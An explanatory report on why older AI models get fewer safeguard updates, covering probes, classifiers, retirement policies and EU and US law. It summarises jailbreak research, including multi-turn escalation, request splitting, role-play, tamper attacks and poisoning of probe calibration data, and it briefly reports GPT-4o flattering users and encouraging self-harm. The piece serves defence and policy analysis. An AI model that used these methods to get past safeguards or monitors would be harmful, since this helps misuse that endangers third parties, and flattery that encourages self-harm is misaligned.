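It is also a weak argument for models that have only recently become outdated, such as Opus 4.6, which kept its abilities when Anthropic began recommending newer models. Opus 4.6 ranked first on the Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests, when it came out in February 2026, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes strong abilities in software engineering and in tasks that the model carries out on its own. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 protections. These are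 the stricter safeguards that the company introduced in 2025 for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

A patient attacker will look for the most capable model they can still jailbreak. If the newest models resist, the attacker may well choose one from a few months earlier, especially since stronger models lose less of their ability when jailbroken. The added danger depends on how much more capable that model is than the open-weight models anyone can run. For simple work, the gap was already small in June 2026, when the open-weight Kimi K2.7 matched Opus 4.8 on the flaws in Amazon's report. On harder tasks, where open-weight models still fall short, a recent legacy model could give an attacker help that is not freely available elsewhere.

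## Why do older and less used models get fewer safeguard updates?

Company documents confirm that developers put better refusal training into new versions of a model and leave old versions unchanged, and that they reserve some of their strongest external protections for their most capable models. Older models probably also fall behind because developers see fewer new attacks on them and fewer people test them. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, partly because developers rarely announce which models a safeguard update covers.

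### Fixes that come only with a new version

Customers' software requests a Claude model by its ID, such as claude-opus-4-6. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never changes the parameters behind an existing ID and releases improved versions under new IDs. Customers who keep requesting an old ID therefore never get later improvements to refusal training. Microsoft also keeps a model's parameters fixed once the model is generally available on Foundry, its cloud service for AI models.

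Anthropic can still change the safety classifiers around an old model. Its narrower biology classifier, for example, now covers both Fable 5 and its successor, according to Anthropic's announcement *Made with Fable 5.1*. The announcement is less clear about whether Fable 5 also received the new cybersecurity classifiers.

Anthropic defines a legacy model as one that will no longer receive updates, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives a very similar definition. Anthropic's definition is vague about what "updates" are. They can't be changes to the model's parameters, which stay fixed even while a model is current. The definition may mean that Anthropic stops updating the classifiers, or only that it has moved its development work to newer models.

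Developers keep model versions unchanged partly because customers want stability. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* presents unchanging versions as a way for customers to "rely on stable performance". A company that has tested a model on insurance claims, for instance, would have to repeat the tests if the model changed. This demand for stability may also discourage classifier updates, although that is an inference. Anthropic acknowledges that changes to the systems around a model occasionally alter its behaviour slightly, and a developer may not want to risk complaints about a product it plans to withdraw.

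### Detectors that fit only one model

Probes, the detectors that read a model's internal signals, are harder to share between models than separate classifiers are. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured the effect of updating a model but not its probe. They set each probe's cutoff to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later version. Across 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

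The probes could still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones almost as well as before, but their scores had shifted relative to the cutoff. If an update raises every score by 10 points, the prompts stay in the same order, but a harmless request that used to score 55 now scores 65, and a cutoff of 60 blocks it.

Developers can correct this with little effort by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new cutoff. This returned the false positive rate to its target in all of the first nine comparisons. The stored prompts need protection from tampering, though, because when the researchers replaced 1% of them with carefully chosen harmful prompts, the corrected probes caught less than 2% of harmful requests.

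An old model's own probe doesn't drift in this way, because the model's parameters stay the same. But it can still face unfamiliar kinds of attack, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that both probes and language-model classifiers perform worse when the inputs change. The developer might then build a better probe for its newest model, but would have to fit it again for each older one.

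*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the work involved. A team at the AI company Reflection AI trained a probe for its model Beam on more than a million labelled passages. In a replay of attacks that had adapted to Beam, the probe reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. To protect another model, the team would have to train a new probe, but it could reuse the labels. It had already run conversations from other models through Beam to collect Beam's internal signals, and it could run the same text through an older model.

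The need to refit probes is documented, but the claim that developers skip this work for older models is an inference. If they do skip it, a separate classifier may not fully make up for the loss. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier are less likely to make the same mistakes than two separate classifiers. Each refitted probe also needs its own tests, which adds to the work of maintaining several models.

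### Fewer attacks to learn from and fewer testers

A new jailbreak can take longer to discover on a model with little traffic. Sangfor's software, for example, alerts staff once 30 unusual conversations form a cluster. Suppose a new jailbreak appears in one of every million requests. A model that receives 10 million requests a day would reach 30 examples in three days, while one that receives 100,000 would take 300 days.

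This disadvantage is inferred, and it shrinks if the developer combines traffic from all its models. A shared classifier can then use examples from the busy model to protect both. The little-used model remains exposed mainly to attacks that work only on it. Some older models also have plenty of traffic, as Opus 4.6 did in August.

There is better evidence that Anthropic has had less access to some customers' traffic on older models. When it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began storing their prompts and answers for at least 30 days on every cloud platform. InfoQ (2026) reported that on Amazon's Bedrock service, this meant data left Amazon's security boundary. Anthropic wanted the data partly to catch new jailbreaks, and its *Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. Customers whose agreements barred such storage could keep using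 earlier Claude models on the old terms, which left Anthropic with less data to search on those models.

The difference narrowed in September, when Anthropic began letting eligible business customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without this storage while it prepares a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud.

Companies also concentrate their testing on new releases. Before launching Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to attack its cybersecurity safeguards and had the security company Gray Swan run automated tests. Anthropic set up its HackerOne programme for Fable 5, and OpenAI's biology bounty was for GPT-5.5. The companies' reasons are less well documented, but the newest models can usually do the most harm, and red-teamers' time is expensive. A developer that mostly tests its flagship will learn less about attacks that work only on its older models.

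### Protections that depend on a model's abilities

Some protections exclude weaker models by design. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes extra automated monitoring for models that the company rates "High" or "Critical" for cybersecurity. It lists GPT-5.6 Cyber as "High" and GPT-6 Cyber as "Critical". If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can suspend the responsible user's access, or the whole organisation's if it hasn't given its users separate identifiers. Models rated below "High" don't get these checks, whatever their age.

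It makes sense to devote the most resources to protecting the models that could do the most damage. Fable 5's blocked requests are passed to Opus 4.8 for the same reason, since it lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But Anthropic's comparison after the Amazon report showed that weaker models can still help with simpler attacks. A cybersecurity classification is also irrelevant to the explicit content that TechCrunch obtained from Opus 4.6.

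### How long old models stay in service

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model. Specialised variants get at least three months, and previews may get as little as two weeks. The company can shut models down sooner for safety or compliance reasons.

Models often stay available much longer than the notice period. OpenAI scheduled the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which Shen's team had tested with the DAN prompts, for shutdown on 28 September 2026, almost three years after its release. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity. OpenAI doesn't specify which safeguards would protect those copies.

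Anthropic says it retires models to free computing capacity for new ones, and it gives at least 60 days' notice before doing so. It lists Opus 4.6 as "Active (legacy)" and advises customers to consider Opus 5 instead, but won't retire Opus 4.6 before 5 February 2027, a year after its release.

Claude Opus 3 is an exception. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of the Claude app, and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that researchers found the model unusually interesting and many users were attached to its character. Anthropic also considered it the best aligned Claude model when it was released. More generally, Anthropic worries that retiring models could harm research, safety and perhaps the models themselves, whose moral status it considers uncertain.

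Anthropic has not promised to do the same for every model, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. Its announcement doesn't cover how it will maintain Opus 3's safeguards. This omission matters because the role-play technique in TechCrunch's tests still worked on Opus 3 seven months after the model's retirement.

### When a cloud partner serves the model

Anthropic runs the Claude service on Microsoft Foundry itself, and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* confirms that its own safety systems flag content there. It can therefore update those systems directly. Amazon operates Bedrock, and Google operates one of the two Claude services on its cloud. The retirement dates in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* are months later than Anthropic's:

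| Model | Anthropic's retirement date | Last date on Bedrock | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 21 July 2025 | 27 November 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 8 January 2027 | 5 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 8 April 2027 | 4 months |

Neither company's retirement policy assigns responsibility for updating the classifiers during that extra time. AWS describes an "active" model as one that its provider is still working on, which suggests that providers do less for legacy models but doesn't prove that safeguard updates stop. Sonnet 4.5 is particularly relevant because Anthropic built one of its probe systems specifically for it.

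Amazon limits who can use legacy models. New customers can't use them, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without activity. But regular users keep their access, including any who are misusing the model. Amazon also allows a customer and the model's developer to make private arrangements after the final date.

Partners can add their own safeguards. Microsoft documents a default filter for hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and prompt injection, which covers every Foundry model except audio ones. But Microsoft has not evaluated Anthropic's models, or the open models it offers from the Hugging Face library, against its safety standards, and it tells customers to run their own tests.

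### Why developers can't update downloaded copies

Amazon plans to stop offering several open-weight models on Bedrock on 30 March 2027, including Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, but anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference between hosted and downloaded models with two examples from OpenAI. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model was too eager to please and encouraged self-harm, so the company restored a previous version. It could not have done that for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

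Unlike most of the other causes, this one is a firm technical limit. Users can also remove a model's original protections, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models.

Even unmodified models can be vulnerable to attack in long conversations. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a study for Cisco, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open-weight models. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts, then held 499 longer conversations across all the models, most lasting five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo acted as the attacker, adapting to each reply, and also judged whether the attack had succeeded. It pursued 96 harmful aims using five strategies, such as gradual escalation or splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces.

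| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% |

The average rose from about 13% to 64%. The two tests used different sets of requests, so the length of the conversations may not explain the whole increase. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also an old model by then, and a better attacker might have succeeded more often.

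Cisco's researchers attribute the differences partly to developers' priorities. Meta expects the companies that use Llama to add their own protections, and Mistral acknowledged that its model had no moderation mechanisms. The researchers credit Gemma's result to Google's emphasis on safety. Another possible explanation is that Gemma 3 1B was by far the smallest model in the test and sometimes failed to follow the attack, as Huang's team had found with other small models.

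*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a follow-up study, found that hosted models could be just as vulnerable to multi-turn attacks as open-weight models. Success rates across 15 closed models ranged from 7.89% to 88.30%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from 18.10% with single prompts to 73.35% in conversations. However, a hosted model's developer can respond with a new classifier that reaches every user.

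### Protections that survive alteration

Researchers have tried to build refusals that users can't easily train away, with little success so far. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions with published defences against tampering. They tried nine ways of altering a model, either by training it further or by manipulating its internal signals, and searched for the most effective settings for each method.

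The researchers scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. They counted an attack only if the altered model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a badly damaged model would be of little use to an attacker. All 21 models, including the five defended versions, reached at least 0.74 under their worst attack.

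Hossain and colleagues note that the inventors of such defences had often reported resistance to thousands of steps of harmful training in earlier tests, but independent attackers found that the best defences withstood only several hundred.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is more promising, although it can't help a model that is already released. Casper and colleagues conclude that this works better for whole scientific fields, such as the biology relevant to weapons, than for niche topics or general behaviour such as toxicity. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but threw out many harmless documents. It is also unclear how developers could remove knowledge of hacking without weakening a model's ability to defend computer systems.

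### What an operator can still add

A company that runs an open-weight model for its own customers can build many of the protections that a hosted model's developer would provide. Chang and colleagues at Cisco recommend standing instructions that limit the model to its intended task, separate filters for prompts and answers, limits on the number of requests, and regular testing. The filters do not have to come from the model's developer, so the company can update them even if the developer no longer updates the model.

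Operators can also fit their own probes, because they have access to the model's internal signals. Alfano and colleagues connected theirs to vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models. The probe slowed SGLang's text generation by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users and an extra graphics chip to run the probe. An operator would still need labelled examples and staff to keep the probe current, which may be difficult for a small company.

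### Is low popularity itself a cause?

There is little direct evidence on this question. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it was retiring several older models with "declining usage", so low demand may lead a company to withdraw a model rather than leave it running without updates. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* reports that Amazon was reducing work on several of its Nova models to focus on a new flagship effort. This suggests that less important models lose staff, but it doesn't show that their safeguards stopped improving.

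Less prominent models don't always perform worse against attacks. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate in Conley and Chang's tests, at 7.89%, compared with 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68% for GPT-5.4. The tests measured each model only once, so they can't show how often its developer updated the safeguards.

The evidence on small developers is also weak. Chang and colleagues at Cisco found no acknowledgement of safety or security in the technical reports for the Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral models they tested. But Alibaba is one of the world's largest technology companies, so its omission suggests different priorities more than a lack of resources. To isolate the effect of popularity, researchers would need to follow models of similar age and ability from the same developer and record how soon each received a fix for the same jailbreak.

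## How could older models be kept safe or taken out of service?

A company that hosts an older model can protect it better, limit who uses it, or withdraw it. Sharing one safety classifier across all models is the cheapest way to keep old ones protected. Restricting access is often the best compromise for models that are still capable enough to be dangerous. Companies mostly make these choices themselves. As of December 2026, the European Union's rules for advanced AI come closest to requiring protection throughout a model's life, but they set no minimum number of years.

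### A shared classifier and repeated tests

If the same classifier guards every hosted model, a retrained version can protect the old models on the same day as the flagship. The main cost is computing, which adds proportionally more to the cost of running cheap models. Suppose it costs 10 cents to generate an answer with a flagship model, 1 cent with a small older one, and 0.1 cents to check either answer. The classifier then adds 1% to the flagship's bill and 10% to the older model's.

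Old models behind a shared classifier would still lack the internal probes that Timm and colleagues recommend as a further layer, unless someone fitted a probe to each model. The classifier would also miss any subject it was not trained to recognise, such as sexual content if its training covered only weapons and cyberattacks.

When someone reports a jailbreak of one model, developers could look for such gaps by trying it on every other version still in service. The first stage of FAR.AI's test used 40 requests per attack, so a company with ten models could screen a new attack with 400 requests, then run fuller tests only on the models where the attack worked.

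Passing such a test is weak evidence of safety, because an attack that fails on one model may need only small changes to work. If the model fails the test and the classifier can't block the attack without also blocking many harmless requests, the developer has to restrict the model, withdraw it or accept the risk. Repeated tests are most useful when the developer has decided in advance how to respond to different results.

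### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

One possible pass mark is the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which FAR.AI published with its leaderboard in July 2026. To meet version 1.0, a model's safeguards must stop any known or easily discovered jailbreak of the types FAR.AI lists from reliably obtaining usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The list consists of the 67 building blocks from FAR.AI's tests and the ways of combining them.

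Timm and colleagues based the standard on what competitors already do, and they argue that developers can meet it with publicly described defences that several companies use. A model that fails can therefore be jailbroken in ways that better engineering would have prevented. The standard leaves out adaptive attacks and many kinds of harm, so a model that passes may still be insecure.

Developers could add some of the recommended defences to an old model. These include filters that decode disguised text and take the whole conversation into account, and monitors that check any reasoning the model produces before it answers. Training the model to put its developer's instructions above the user's is also recommended, but this changes the model's parameters, so it would have to wait for a new version.

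The standard applies to "frontier" models, which usually means the most capable ones available. An ageing model may therefore fall outside the standard at about the time its developer stops improving it. FAR.AI's first tests covered only the companies' newest models at the time, and FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release.

The same tests would work on older hosted models, and the computing would be affordable. Based on FAR.AI's average costs, its random search cost about $3,700 for Grok 4.5 (63 jailbreaks at $58 each) and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 at $278). Those totals exclude staff time, and a more expensive model would cost more to test.

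*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the AI they buy to meet the standard. This requirement would cover older models too if it applied to the exact version a public agency uses, for as long as the agency uses it.

### Publishing an end date for safeguard support

Software companies often announce how long they will supply security fixes. Microsoft, for example, ended standard support for Windows 10 in October 2025, about ten years after releasing it. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require such announcements for most connected products from December 2027. Manufacturers will have to tell buyers the month and year support ends and, where technically feasible, notify users when that date arrives.

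AI companies publish retirement dates for their models, but customers can't tell from these how long the classifiers around a model will stay current. A developer could publish a second date for that. It could promise, for instance, to update a model's classifiers until June 2028 and to withdraw the model by that month. To keep the promise, the developer would have to pay for tests and updates on a model that may be earning less each month.

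An end date would also tell attackers when a model's protection will stop improving. That is a good reason to retire the model as soon as support ends, but a weaker reason to keep the date secret, since attackers can test the model's protection by trying to jailbreak it.

A warning also does less good for AI than for ordinary software. Someone who keeps using an unsupported operating system mainly puts their own computer and data at risk, so a warning gives them a reason to upgrade. Someone misusing an old AI model wants weak safeguards, and the victims are usually other people who didn't choose the model. An end date would still help a business that runs a public chatbot, because it could move to a better protected model in time.

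Security fixes are also easier to separate from other changes in ordinary software than in AI models. *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), prepared by European Commission staff, explains that manufacturers should deliver security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible, so that users can get the fix without accepting the features. AI developers can update a classifier this way, but customers get improved refusal training only by moving to a new model.

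### Earlier retirement and the case against it

Withdrawing a hosted model ends its misuse on that service and removes the cost of maintaining it. Companies already retire models much sooner than most software. OpenAI released the original GPT-5 in August 2025 and scheduled its shutdown for 11 December 2026, 16 months later. OpenAI can also shut models down faster for safety reasons, which would let it respond to a serious jailbreak that it could not block.

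Retirement can disrupt products that customers have built around a model. Some customers trained their own versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on examples from their work, and OpenAI scheduled those versions for shutdown in October 2026, along with the originals. To replace them, customers would have to repeat the training on a newer model. They have little time, because even active customers lose access to OpenAI's self-service training tool on 6 January 2027.

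Once a company withdraws dated versions of a model, like those that Shen's team compared, outside researchers can no longer check the team's results or test whether a new attack would have worked on those versions.

Some users are also attached to particular models, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 3. Anthropic has committed to preserving the parameters of its retired models and interviewing each model about its retirement and preferences. After Opus 3's interview, the company gave the model a newsletter for its essays, which staff review before posting. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's interview answers may depend on the context.

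Preserving a model is much less risky than serving it. Nobody outside the company can jailbreak a stored model unless its parameters are stolen. The company could also bring the model back later with better classifiers. But storage alone doesn't help the customers and users who want to keep talking to the model.

Earlier retirement can make users less safe if the replacement is easier to misuse. In August 2026 F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, gave Grok 4.5 45.20 on its security index, the lowest score of any model on its leaderboard. The previous version, Grok 4.3, had scored 70.28. Franco's comparison of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 raised a similar concern. A developer should therefore test the replacement on the same attacks before withdrawing the old model. Retirement may also lead some customers to switch to an open-weight model with no outside safeguards.

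### Does restricted access satisfy both sides?

A company could keep an old model running but limit access to people with a good reason to use it. This suits researchers best, because they are few, can explain what they need, and often work for institutions that can confirm who they are. The company would still have to check applicants and pay to run the model, however few people used it.

Restricted access can work for established products too, especially if the company limits each customer to a known task. An insurer that uses an old model to sort claims doesn't need answers about virology or exploits, so a classifier could block those subjects very strictly for that customer with few false positives. The same classifier would produce many more false positives if it were applied to the general public.

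Approval doesn't guarantee safe use, however. An approved customer may run a chatbot that sends the model prompts from thousands of strangers, and criminals can steal an approved account.

Users who are attached to an older model are the hardest group to accommodate, because there may be many of them and they want open-ended conversation. Restrictions can become quite loose, as with Opus 3, which is open to any paying user of the Claude app. Anthropic also says it intends to approve requests from developers "liberally". A subscription fee prevents some casual misuse, but it does not establish who users are or why they want the model.

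Whether such loose access is acceptable depends on the model. For one as old as Opus 3, the main concern is the sexual role-play that TechCrunch obtained from it, which calls for age checks and a suitable classifier more than for vetting users by profession. But for a model that was among the best in the world six months ago, restricting access to vetted customers would remove much of the danger while keeping important products and research going, though some ordinary users would lose access.

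### Can the Cyber Resilience Act apply to AI models?

The European Union law requires the maker of a covered product to set a support period, during which it must deal with vulnerabilities effectively. The period must reflect how long people can be expected to use the product, and must be at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. If the maker can't make a faulty product comply with the law, it may have to withdraw or recall it. Most of these duties start on 11 December 2027. The duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting began on 11 September 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin points out that this duty also covers older products and continues after support ends.

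The law can apply to AI, and it has a separate article on products that also count as high-risk AI systems under the EU's AI Act. But it covers only hardware and software that a company supplies to users, which leaves out most hosted models. In guidance published in July 2026 and quoted by Lewis Silkin, the Commission said that software that runs remotely and that users merely access "is not, on that basis alone, a product with digital elements".

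As an exception, the European Union law covers remote computing that a covered product needs in order to work, if the product's maker also designed the remote part. The law's example is a phone app that depends on its manufacturer's own online service. An AI company's chat app seems to fit that description. If so, the law could cover a model when people use it through the developer's app, but not when businesses reach the same model directly over the internet. This is an inference, and the Commission has not yet settled the question. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission has indicated that later guidance may address how the law fits with the AI Act.

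Open-weight models do reach the user's computer, but the law largely exempts free and open-source software that nobody is making money from. Some open-weight models may not qualify for that exemption, because their licences restrict what people can do with them. The law also defines software as computer code, so lawyers could argue over whether a file of parameters counts. Even if a developer had to publish fixes, a manufacturer is not responsible when users don't install them, according to answers from European Commission staff. The law therefore can't solve the problem of old downloaded copies.

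It is also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, which the law defines as a weakness in a product that a cyber threat can exploit. An attack that makes an AI assistant leak its user's files easily fits this definition. A jailbreak that gives a willing user instructions for a weapon fits much less well, because the product and its data may remain secure. The law was written to protect products and networks, so it may not cover the worst kinds of misuse.

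Where the law does apply, it may not keep old versions safe for long. A company that has released a substantially changed version can limit its fixes to that version if users of older ones can upgrade free of charge and without extra costs. Under the July guidance, extra costs are unusual burdens, such as having to buy new hardware, so the ordinary work of adapting to a new version might not count. Users would have a stronger objection if the new model had a higher price, because the upgrade would no longer be free. The five-year minimum may not help either, since a company that expects to retire a model after 16 months could argue for a 16-month support period.

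The testing duty could be more useful. Orrick explains that manufacturers must test their products regularly throughout the support period and check whether new threats call for new tests. Applied to an old AI model, that would mean trying recent jailbreaks on it as well as those known at its release.

Some of the responsibility may fall on businesses that build AI into their products. The law firm CMS argues that it makes little legal difference whether they use a commercial service or an open-source model. Their responsibility is clearest when the model is a component that runs inside the product. If a toy maker builds in an open-weight model and the model's developer won't fix a vulnerability, the toy maker has to deal with it, perhaps by disabling a feature or switching to another model. That would give product makers a reason to choose models with a published support period.

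### What AI laws require for models already on the market

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) covers only models that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission says the chapter concerns only the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

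In Commitment 5, companies that sign the chapter promise to maintain appropriate safety measures "along the entire model lifecycle" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). They also recognise that they need to keep assessing whether those measures work. On a natural reading, these promises still apply after the company releases a newer model. They are the clearest legal basis for expecting safeguard updates on older models.

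The rules also cover models that predate them. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. For newer models, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. These include requesting information, demanding access to a model and ordering a recall.

Commitment 5 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. It doesn't set a support period in years or require an old model to have the same classifiers as a new one. A company could reasonably argue that a weak old model needs less protection, but that would be harder to argue for a recent flagship.

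Three American states have passed laws on advanced AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage serious risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and imposes similar duties, but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

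None of these main duties requires developers to keep updating an older model's safeguards, support a model for a minimum time or withdraw one that has become easy to jailbreak. The laws could still affect older models indirectly. A developer might have to report a serious incident even if it involved a legacy model, and an auditor might check whether the developer had kept its published promises. Much would then depend on whether the developer's framework includes any promises about older models.
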